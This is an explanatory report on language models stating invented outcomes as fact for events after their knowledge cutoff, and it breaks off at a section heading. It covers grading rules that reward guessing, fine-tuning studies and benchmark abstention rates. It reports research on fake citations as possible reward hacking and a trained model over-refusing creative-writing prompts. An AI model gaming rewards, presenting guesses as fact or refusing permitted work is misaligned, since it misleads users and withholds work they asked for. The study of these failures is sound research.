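# Confabulated answers about events after a language model's knowledge cutoff

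## Knowledge cutoffs and the kinds of answer a model can give about later events

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of what it can state about the world comes from a large body of training text, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. When people ask about later events, such as elections, matches and product launches, some models answer that they do not know, some offer a guess and label it as a guess, and some state an invented outcome as fact. Researchers call this last behaviour confabulation.

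### How a model comes to have a cutoff

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes text from the web and other sources, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the stage at which a model acquires its knowledge of language and of the world. Given a question, the pre-trained model produces a likely continuation of the text, which may or may not be an answer.

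Post-training is all the training that follows this first pass. Developers typically train the model on written instructions paired with responses. They then use a second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, to score the first model's outputs and push it towards higher scores. During post-training, the model develops the habit of answering questions and, to the extent it ever does, the habit of abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge (many papers call this refusal).

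A model's parameters stay fixed after its developer releases it, and by then its cutoff is already months old. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) puts the gap for OpenAI's GPT-4o at seven months, from October 2023 to May 2024. The reasons it gives for why developers do not keep training are the cost, the need to filter new data, and "catastrophic forgetting", in which new material damages what the model learned before. The gap can be shorter for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and APIYI (2026), a reseller of model access, dates the release to 3 September, about four months later. After release, the time since the cutoff keeps growing for as long as people use the model.

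The stated cutoff is the date given by the developer, the prompt or the model, and it can differ from the real one by years. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists three conflicting dates for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B: OpenAI states July 2024, the model gives September 2021 when asked, and its accuracy on news questions drops in September 2023. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) traces part of this mismatch to the training text. New web crawls contain much old text, and deduplication software misses near-copies of old pages. The RedPajama models fit the 2019 versions of Wikipedia articles best, even though their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

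Models also know less about the period just before their cutoff. Anthropic publishes two dates for this reason. According to its *The next generation of Claude Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on data through July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January of that year. The date when knowledge declines also depends on the subject. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama-3.3-70B, but Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found that its accuracy on dated US financial facts falls to chance after mid-2021. Pęzik and colleagues place its last big drop on news questions in September 2023. For GPT-5, the measured and stated dates in the financial test agree. A model may also know a few facts from after its stated cutoff, because developers may collect post-training data later than the main text. Paleka, Goel and colleagues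 (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, therefore treat the stated cutoff as a guideline and only the release date as a strict upper bound.

Many products let the model search the web for facts from after its cutoff. The model may still have to respond without those facts if search is off, returns too little, or never runs because the model did not treat the question as one about recent events.

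### Three kinds of question

A model with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 can recall who won the 2024 US Open women's singles final, because the match took place before the cutoff and the training text covers it many times. If someone asks the model who will win the tournament in 2035, any sensible answer is a forecast, because nobody knows yet.

The post-cutoff question falls between these, because its answer was settled after the model's training text ended. Pęzik and colleagues give a good example in a passage on questions that a model can get right by guessing: who won the US Open women's semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula on 4 September 2025? Millions of people know the answer, but the model cannot.

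The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction formally. A fact is "model-agnostic unknown" if no human knows it. It is "model-specific unknown" if humans know it but, for every phrasing *q* of the question and its correct answer *a*, the probability *P*(*a*|*q*) that the model assigns to *a* is below some threshold ε. This definition suits questions with many possible answers but fits the tennis question badly. A model with no information about the match must still split its probability between two players, and may well give 60% to the right one.

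Post-cutoff questions are hard for a model because their wording doesn't show whether the event came before or after its cutoff. "Who won the semi-final" looks the same for a 2024 match as for a 2025 one, and in the training text a name usually follows a question of that form. A date in the question helps only if the model compares it with its own cutoff, and models are often wrong about their cutoff, as GPT-OSS-120B was by two years or more. The parameters also don't track the current date. On 3 September 2025, anyone answering the tennis question could only forecast the result. Two days later the result was on record, so the same sentence, "Sabalenka wins", was now a report instead of a prediction, although nothing in the model had changed.

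### Five answers to the tennis question

Sabalenka won the match, in three sets. The answers below are illustrations written for the purpose, and no particular model produced them.

| Kind of answer | What the model writes | Winner correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | "My training data ends in January 2025, so I don't know who won that match." | No winner given |
| Labelled forecast | "I can't know the result. Sabalenka beat Pegula in the 2024 final, so my guess is Sabalenka, at perhaps 65%." | Yes |
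| Confabulation | "Aryna Sabalenka won the semi-final." | Yes |
| Confabulation | "Jessica Pegula won the semi-final, 6–4, 7–5." | No |
| Denial | "Sabalenka and Pegula did not play each other at the 2025 US Open." | No winner given; the claim is false |

A labelled forecast is a guess about an outcome, presented as a guess. A confabulation is an answer that the model presents as fact without the knowledge to support it. The distinction depends on what information the model had and how the answer presents the outcome. Either kind of answer can turn out to be right or wrong.

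Suppose Pegula had won. The forecast in the table would have named the wrong player, but it would have been just as honest. The confabulation that was right by luck would have been wrong, and the other would have been right by luck, even though the model had written the same words on the same basis. Sabalenka did win, so a reader who believed "Aryna Sabalenka won the semi-final" would have ended up with a true belief, but only by luck and with no warning that the answer was a guess.

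Correct answers do carry some evidence of knowledge, in proportion to how hard they are to guess. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks at random among *n* equally likely options. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that it knew by *n*. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model knew, a correct answer to a question with two options lifts that to only 18%. A correct date of death, out of the 365 days of a known year, lifts it to nearly 98%. For the tennis match, timing can rule knowledge out altogether. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 has a stated cutoff of January 2025 and came out in May 2025, so its original training text cannot contain a match from that September, and a correct name from the bare model is luck or good forecasting. Between a model's stated cutoff and its release, an observer has no such guarantee, and a correct, confident answer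 may be real recall. (How graders should score guesses is a question for the theory of training.)

To count as a guess, an answer has to present the outcome itself as uncertain. An answer can open with an accurate notice that the training data ends in January 2025 and then narrate a later tennis match, set by set, in the past tense. The narrative is still a confabulation, because nothing marks the score as a guess. Some wordings, such as "Sabalenka likely won", are borderline, so researchers who sort answers into these kinds have to pick a rule and apply it consistently.

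Denials have their own row because they can look like caution. Paleka and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which GPT-4o, asked when the US and Chinese presidents met in 2023, replied that there was "no public record of a specific meeting". The presidents had met that November, a month after the model's stated cutoff. Answering "I have no record" would have been an abstention, but GPT-4o made a false claim about the world. Automatic graders can miss this difference. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a grading model might give high marks to the answer that the boxer George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", when he had died in March of that year.

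### Why "confabulation" as well as "hallucination"

"Hallucination" is an older and much more common term than "confabulation" for false output from a language model. In medicine, it means perceiving something that is not there, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing a false memory without intending to deceive, though they grant that fewer people understand it. This term also has limits. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that models resemble patients in their observable behaviour, because both fill gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

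The better reason for a second word is that "hallucination" covers too much. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported doing so in their own work. A study that doesn't distinguish them can count "I'm not sure, but maybe Pegula" and "Pegula won" as the same failure.

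Researchers who use "confabulation" as a technical term disagree about its scope. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the correct protein variant on one run and a neighbouring variant on the next. Kim and colleagues instead require the error to persist. They rephrase the question about ten times and vary the instructions. If any version produces the correct answer, they class the error as a "semantic illusion", a failure to use knowledge that the model has. They call it a confabulation only if no version produces the correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. They name knowledge cutoffs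 as one cause of confabulation.

Neither definition works well on the semi-final. The first leaves out a model that always answers "Pegula", because that answer is not arbitrary. A model that picks one of the two names at random each time will say "Sabalenka" at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, so under the second definition it counts as knowing a result it cannot know. Both definitions also require a wrong answer, so they exclude one that is correct by luck. For post-cutoff questions, the broader sense of an unsupported answer presented as fact is more useful. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses a similar sense, describing confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge to support the answer. An observer cannot identify confabulation in this sense from a single answer alone, and also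 has to know, or infer from dates, what the model could have learned.

### Outdated facts and invented events

Old training text also leads models to give answers that are outdated rather than made up. Asked in September 2025 for the reigning Wimbledon women's champion, a model with a January 2025 cutoff may name Barbora Krejčíková, who won in 2024, instead of Iga Świątek, who won in July 2025. Adding "as of January 2025" to an answer distinguishes the two errors. It makes the Wimbledon answer true, but it does not do the same for "Jessica Pegula won the semi-final, 6–4, 7–5", because the training text never supported that claim. Denials are often borderline cases, because many of them repeat something that used to be true, as with George Foreman.

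Outdated answers can do harm. When Pęzik and colleagues asked a Llama 3.1 model about lead levels in factory workers' blood, it relied on older, laxer American standards and gave no hint that the information might be outdated. But such answers are poor evidence of what a model does when it has nothing to recall, and they don't show that the model lacks the newer fact. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map. When the question carried no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89% or more of cases about units that the reform had merged into others. *ViAdminShift* warns that plain questioning would class most models that have learned of the change as outdated.

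## Theory: honest guesses, invented reports and what training rewards

### What makes a guess honest

A guess about a post-cutoff event is honest if the answer states that the model does not know the outcome, the confidence expressed matches the grounds for the guess, and those grounds either predate the cutoff or come from the user or a search tool. For a model whose knowledge ends in January 2025, this answer about the US Open semi-final meets all three conditions: "I can't know the result, but Sabalenka beat Pegula in the 2024 final, so I'd put her at 60%."

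Small changes can make an honest guess overconfident or partly invented. At 95%, the guess is still labelled as a guess, but one earlier final is thin evidence for near-certainty. If the reason becomes "she hasn't dropped a set this fortnight", the probability may still be sensible, but the model has no information about that fortnight, so the reason is made up. Readers can easily miss this because the label applies only to the outcome.

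Some answers are harder to classify, such as an invented match narrative that comes with a true notice about the training cutoff. The notice does not make the narrative honest, because it does not present the details as guesses. Opening with "here is one way it might have gone" would make it honest, since that phrase applies to every detail that follows.

Fiction is an exception. If a user asks for an imaginary match report, unhedged past-tense sentences mislead nobody in the conversation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same exception in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* when they say that post-training should stop models from producing confident falsehoods. The exception depends on the user having asked for invention, and a user who asks "write me a report of the semi-final" may well want the real one.

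The hardest case to judge is a scheduled event that is almost certain to happen. A model with a January 2025 cutoff could learn from published calendars that the 2025 US Open would take place in New York. If it later writes that the tournament "took place in New York", its confidence is about right, but it is presenting a schedule as if it were a record of the event. Wimbledon was on the calendar for 2020 too, and the organisers cancelled it. "Was due to take place" is true either way and adds only a few words. Still, when an event is 99% likely, stating it as fact does little harm, and an answer that hedged every such sentence would be tiresome to read.

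### The Brier score and the tennis match

The Brier score measures whether confidence matches the evidence. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose the evidence from before the cutoff supports a 60% chance that Sabalenka wins. An answer of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if she wins and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if she loses, so its average score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Stating the win as fact is equivalent to answering 1.0, which scores 0 if she wins and 1 if she loses, for an average of 0.40.

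In general, if the chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the uncertainty of the match, which nobody with the same evidence can avoid. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than the real chance, here 0.4² = 0.16. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a model does best on average by reporting the probability its evidence supports.

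Sabalenka did win, so on this one match the flat answer scores a perfect 0 and the honest forecast scores 0.16. The penalty for false certainty becomes clear only over many questions. Across a hundred such matches, the flat answers would get about 40 penalty points and the forecasts about 24.

Adding details such as an exact score makes an invented report look better sourced but far less likely to be true. As a rough illustration, suppose that Sabalenka has a 60% chance of beating Pegula, that 60% of her wins over Pegula would come in two sets, and that any given set score, such as 6–4, has a 20% chance. "Sabalenka won 6–4, 6–4" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 1.4%. Stating it as fact carries an average penalty of 0.986, close to the maximum of 1, while assigning it a probability of 1.4% carries one of 0.014. An exact three-set score has a probability of about one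 in a thousand.

The Brier score depends only on the forecast probability and the outcome, so a 60% forecast gets the same score whether the reasons given for it are real or invented.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models use a cruder rule, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this rule makes confabulation persist through post-training. Someone who thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right expects *p* points for giving it and none for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Naming Sabalenka earns 0.6 points on average and guessing the exact score earns 0.014, both more than abstaining earns.

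Developers compare models on these tests. Kalai and colleagues imagine one model that never hallucinates and admits when it is unsure, and another that is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. The second model gets the higher score. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward for declining in four other well-known benchmarks, and it also describes a more direct incentive to guess. When developers train a model by reinforcement on school mathematics problems, any response without the right number earns zero, including one that declines to answer.

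Most benchmarks in these lists test mathematics, science or coding, where the right answer does not depend on the date. Grading can therefore cause confabulation about tennis results only if the habit of always answering spreads from those subjects to news. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* holds that this habit does spread to questions a model should decline.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target *t* in the question. The test then gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. The expected score for answering is

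*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). Naming Sabalenka at 60% then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. The table applies each rule to flat answers.

| Flat answer | Chance it is right | Average mark, right-or-wrong | Average mark, *t* = 0.75 | Average Brier score |
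|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sabalenka won" | 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| "Sabalenka won 6–4, 6–4" | 1.4% | 0.014 | −2.94 | 0.986 |
| "The 2025 US Open took place in New York" | 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | – |

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), rewards abstention instead of penalizing errors. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) states the rule as 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for an abstention. The break-even point is still a confidence of *t*. With *t* = 0.75, abstaining on the semi-final earns 0.75 and naming Sabalenka earns 0.6 on average.

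Neither version handles labelled forecasts well. A grader can count "I can't know, but my guess is Sabalenka, at 60%" as an answer, which gives no credit for the label, or as an abstention, which gives no credit for the guess. Under a target of 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, even though its forecast would be useful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct, incorrect, I don't know" is an incomplete set of categories. Their rule can teach a model to stop inventing results, but a developer would need something like the Brier score to teach it to forecast them.

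### What the statistical theorem covers

The same paper contains a theorem about errors in base models, which have only been through pre-training. Its assumptions matter because journalists and researchers sometimes cite such results as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

The theorem concerns "arbitrary facts", such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Each question has one right answer, which nature picks at random from a set of equally likely options, independently of every other question. The training text contains no errors, there is only one way to write each fact, and test questions come from the same distribution as training questions. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is then at least

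*s* − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. *K* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a billion examples, the third term is about 0.005. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once and the model is well calibrated, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

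The proof allows for a model that has memorised everything it has seen, including facts that appear only once, so the guaranteed errors fall on facts missing from the training data. The share of facts that appear once matters because it is a good estimate, due to Alan Turing, of how often the next question will be one that the training data never answered.

The central step of the theorem's proof also applies to a match played after the cutoff. Training cannot depend on an answer that the data lacks, so the proof treats each missing answer as if it were decided after training had finished. The semi-final result actually was decided then. The number *s* does not carry over, because it estimates how many facts the training text could have contained but happened to miss, and text from before January 2025 could not have contained a result from September. Counting old facts also cannot show how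 many of a user's questions will concern later events.

The bound also depends heavily on the number of options, as the tennis question shows. With two players there is one wrong answer, so *K* = 1, the second term is 2, and the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. A completed best-of-three match has 1,470 possible scorelines, which makes the second term negligible, but the theorem requires all scorelines to be equally likely, and real ones are not.

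*Innovation* (2026) points out that the theorem's predecessor, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the training distribution can produce, with no separate notion of truth. If that distribution stops at the cutoff, a correct report of a later match counts as a hallucination.

None of this makes confabulation inevitable in a finished chatbot. The bound applies to models with a small *δ*. Pre-training tends to produce a small *δ*, but post-training can increase it. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never errs because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know". *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, also argues that confabulation is not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

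### Objections to the incentive account

Some critics think the focus on incentives is mistaken. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, has no mechanism for detecting missing information, so incentives alone cannot make it abstain with perfect precision. In its experiments, an external checker called the "Oracle" controlled when the model could answer, and no false answers got through. This is good evidence that an external checker with the right information can block errors, but it does little to show that the model itself has no usable signal that information is missing.

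Some evidence suggests that language models do have an internal signal of whether they know an answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was free to decline questions, with no stated threshold for doing so. The model's confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question or the other factors tested. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, also find signals of unanswerability inside models that answer anyway. The incentive account doesn't need these signals to be perfectly precise, because even a noisy signal can support much better decisions than always answering.

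It is harder to establish whether grading caused the habit. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base and post-trained versions of open models on 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not, overall, in base models. These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had also registered a prediction in advance that the rise would be concentrated where fabrication is most tempting, and that prediction failed. Models that had only learned to follow instructions might behave the same way. Naboulsi concludes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

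*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) does change the reward, though for short factual answers instead of citations. The usual reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error or an expression of uncertainty. The new one also gives 1 for an expression of uncertainty. Qwen3-8B, an open model that had rarely abstained, then abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. This is the most direct support for the incentive account, because the experiment changed the reward itself. It shows that a different reward can produce abstention, but not quite that the old reward produced the guessing. Under the new reward, a model that declined every question would get full marks. The paper suggests that the model still answers some questions because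 keeping the answers it is confident about earns the reward with the least change to its behaviour.

Post-training does not always push a model towards guessing. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model released at each stage of training, to write biographies of 500 people. The model declined 9 times after training on example answers, 200 times after training on preferences between answers, and 229 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The share of its claims that evidence supported rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. The effect evidently depends on what each stage rewards, and later stages can undo some of the harm done by earlier ones.

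The proposed remedy also has problems. According to Moon, the later version of Kalai and colleagues' paper tested four leading models with stated targets. The models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored better by abstaining on every question. Moon's own tests, on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, had worse results. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a target of 0.75. With that line included, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

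Moon then ran a test in which the models didn't have to judge their own confidence. The prompt gave a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the target, so the model only had to compare the probability with the target. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it, the models averaged 0.037.

Nobody had trained these models on the rule, whereas Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to change so that developers will train for it. Moon did try such training on OLMo 3 7B, but the model still did not consistently apply targets it had not seen in training. Results from models this small may not hold for larger ones. Still, the result suggests caution about any test in which a prompt mentions abstention and the model then abstains, because the model may be responding mostly to the wording rather than to what it knows.

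### Training on facts the model never learned

Another explanation for confabulation is the example answers used in post-training, rather than the grades. The people or models that write these answers may use facts that the trained model never learned, and training pushes the model to produce those answers anyway. The model may memorise the individual fact, but it may also develop a more general tendency to produce a name or date when it has nothing stored.

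Example answers written after the raw text was gathered can teach a model to state things it has no record of. Suppose a developer stops collecting text in January 2025 and commissions example answers that autumn. A writer correctly reports that Sabalenka beat Pegula in a match played after that January. The model has no record of the match, so the example teaches it to state a result without one. An example that named the wrong winner would teach it the same thing.

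Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the first careful test of this idea, which researchers had discussed for several years. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and simple factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They asked the model each question many times, with different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) and varied the share of unknown facts in that set.

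The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped early, the unknown facts did almost no harm. If it continued until the model had memorised everything, accuracy on other questions fell, from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the examples were unknown. When all the examples were unknown, accuracy on facts that the original model had reliably known fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning set, which Gekhman and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the model had learned more generally to give ungrounded answers.

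They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and that accuracy no longer fell with longer training. The study covers a single model. It sorts facts by whether the model can recall them, not by date, so it applies to post-cutoff examples only by analogy.

Becker and colleagues applied the idea to realistic training data, where long answers mix known and unknown claims. In their method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model splits each example answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires factual knowledge. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the example without the unknown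 claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen3-4B, the method kept about 79% of the factual claims.

Training on the rewritten examples made the model more accurate but also much more likely to refuse. On biographies of 500 people, the share of claims that evidence supported rose from 36.0% with the original examples to 56.2%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. On a broader set of 500 entities, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and refusals rose from 2 to 55.

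Some of the new refusals were mistakes. On questions containing made-up concepts, the model declined 66.3% of the unanswerable ones, up from 43.9%, but a larger share of its refusals went to answerable questions. In a test of instruction-following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of the 30 were creative-writing tasks. The training had made the model more cautious without teaching it that users want invention in tasks like these.

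The main objection to this account is that fine-tuning may damage memory instead of teaching a habit. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this by training models on invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" in Greece, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from learning to assert unknown facts, names and codes should cause it equally. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite stored ones that have similar internal representations, so a model that learns about Bergadena can start placing Milan in Greece. When they penalised changes in the model's outputs during training, the drop in accuracy on ordinary facts shrank from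 about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new material.

This weakens the usual reading of the 2024 experiment. Even the success of replacing answers with "I don't know" fits the memory explanation, because it also removes the new facts that would overwrite old ones. But Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Answers to post-cutoff questions can never meet that definition, because the model had no correct answer to lose. Interference explains how a model that knew where Milan is comes to get it wrong, but not why a model names a winner for a match it has no record of.

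An experiment by Becker and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. They kept the prompts, the number of example refusals (302) and the number of example answers (1,777) the same, and varied only the factual claims in the answers. When all of those claims were unknown to the base model, the trained model declined to write 4 of 500 biographies. It declined 13 when known and unknown claims were evenly mixed, and 214 when all the claims were known. The difference therefore came from the content of the answers. This pattern looks like a learned habit, and damage to stored facts would not obviously produce it.

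The effect is far from proportional, however. The share of supported claims was 39.1% with no known claims, 39.5% with half known and 51.8% with all known, so a developer who removed only some of the unknown facts might see little benefit. The answers also differed somewhat in length, and Becker and colleagues ran this test on one small model with one set of examples.

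## Benchmarks: how often models answer questions they cannot know

To measure how often models confabulate about recent events, researchers need questions that nobody could have answered before the event, an estimate of each model's cutoff, and a way to tell answers from abstentions. LLMLagBench, which provided several of the measured cutoffs earlier in this report, has all three. Pęzik and colleagues built it to find cutoffs, but they also counted how often 35 models abstained.

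### Abstention before and after the cutoff

The questions come from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. Pęzik and colleagues grouped the items by story, had the model DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions, and checked every one by hand. They threw out questions that someone could answer from a calendar or general knowledge, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, and kept questions such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. That left 1,713 questions, about seven for each week.

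Every model gets the same prompt, with instructions to answer concisely, add no comments, avoid speculating, and write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compares each answer with the reference answer and scores it 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for a full match. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In a separate pass, DeepSeek-V3 marks abstentions and evasions.

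An algorithm then sorts the scores by date and finds where the average changes abruptly. Each extra break adds a penalty, so small fluctuations don't count as breaks. Many models' scores have two breaks. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The date of the last drop is the best available estimate of the knowledge cutoff.

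The table shows how often nine models abstained before and after that drop. The final column estimates how often each model gave a wholly wrong answer after the drop.

| Model | Abstained before the last drop | Abstained after it | Wholly wrong after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 17% | 99% | about 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 26% | 99% | about 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 37% | 95% | 0–2% |
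| Ministral 8B | about 64% | 92% | about 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 26% | 81% | about 17% |
| Grok-4 | about 7% | 77% | about 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 1% | 46% | 41–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 32% | 49–58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | under 1% | 13% | 73–80% |

The paper gives the "before" rate for only some of these models. The other rates can be calculated from each model's overall rate, because the questions are spread almost evenly over time. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 50% of all questions and on 99% of the roughly 40% that came after its drop in October 2023, so it must have abstained on about 17% of the earlier questions.

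A model that declined every question would score 100% in the "after" column, so the "before" column is needed for comparison. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B came close to this, abstaining on 87% of all questions. It averaged 0.04 out of 2, and the algorithm found no drop in its scores. Ministral 8B's 92% is also less impressive because the model declined about 64% of questions about earlier events too. GPT-4o was the best of the nine at telling the two periods apart, answering about five in six questions about earlier events and one in a hundred about later ones.

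### From abstention rates to confabulation rates

The attempt rate alone doesn't give the number of false answers, because a model that doesn't abstain may still be right, by luck or because it knows something. The average score narrows the range. For every 100 questions from after Gemma 3 4B's last drop, the model abstained on 12.6 and answered 87.4. Its average score was 0.14, so those answers received 14 points in total. A fully right answer gets two points and a partly right one gets one, so between 73.4 and 80.4 of the answers were wholly wrong, depending on whether the points came from 14 partly right answers or 7 fully right ones.

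In general, if a model abstains on a share *a* of questions and averages *m* points out of 2, the share of wholly wrong answers lies between

1 − *a* − *m* and 1 − *a* − *m*/2,

with a floor of zero. For gpt-oss-120b, *a* is 0.322 and *m* is 0.19, which gives 49% to 58%. Where the paper doesn't print the average after the drop, the table uses scores from the public leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain. The calculation assumes that abstentions score zero. If the grader gave some of them points by mistake, the answers earned fewer points and more of them were wrong.

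These figures differ slightly from confabulation rates because the bounds exclude answers that were at least partly right by luck. Pęzik and colleagues give an example of how many points luck can earn. They tested PLLuM, a 24-billion-parameter model developed in Poland, on 252 post-cutoff questions. It got full marks on 20 and half marks on 27, an average of 0.27, and they attribute the full marks to guesses and grading errors. That average is nearly twice Gemma 3 4B's, so Gemma's 14 points are no evidence that it knew anything. If it knew nothing, it confabulated every answer it gave, which was on 87% of the questions.

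Some wrong answers are outdated facts or garbled versions of something the model half remembers, rather than inventions. Garbled recall is a bigger problem when the detected drop comes before the stated cutoff. For gpt-oss-120b the gap is ten months, so about two-fifths of the questions counted as "after" may concern events that were in the training text. The leaderboard scores suggest that the model did recall a few of them, since it averaged 0.24 on events from 2024 and only 0.11 on events from 2025. The 49–58% range therefore mixes failed recall with pure invention. Gemma 3 4B has a similar gap, from January to August 2024, but its average hardly changes (0.17 for 2024 and 0.14 for 2025), so I would trust its figure more as a measure of how it answers questions about events it never saw.

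The same arithmetic works for events before the drop. Gemma 3 4B abstained on 0.4% of those questions and averaged 0.36, so between 64% and 82% of its answers about earlier events were wholly wrong too. Its false answers about 2025 mostly reflect its tendency to answer almost everything. Before its first drop, Grok-4 answered 93.5% of questions and averaged 1.67, which requires at least 83.5 correct answers per hundred questions and leaves at most 10 wrong ones. Afterwards it confabulated more, giving about 20 wrong answers per hundred questions even though it abstained on more than three-quarters of them. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on at most 9% of questions in its earliest period and at most 2% after its last drop. It may confabulate slightly less after its cutoff because it almost completely stops answering.

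### Do smaller models invent more?

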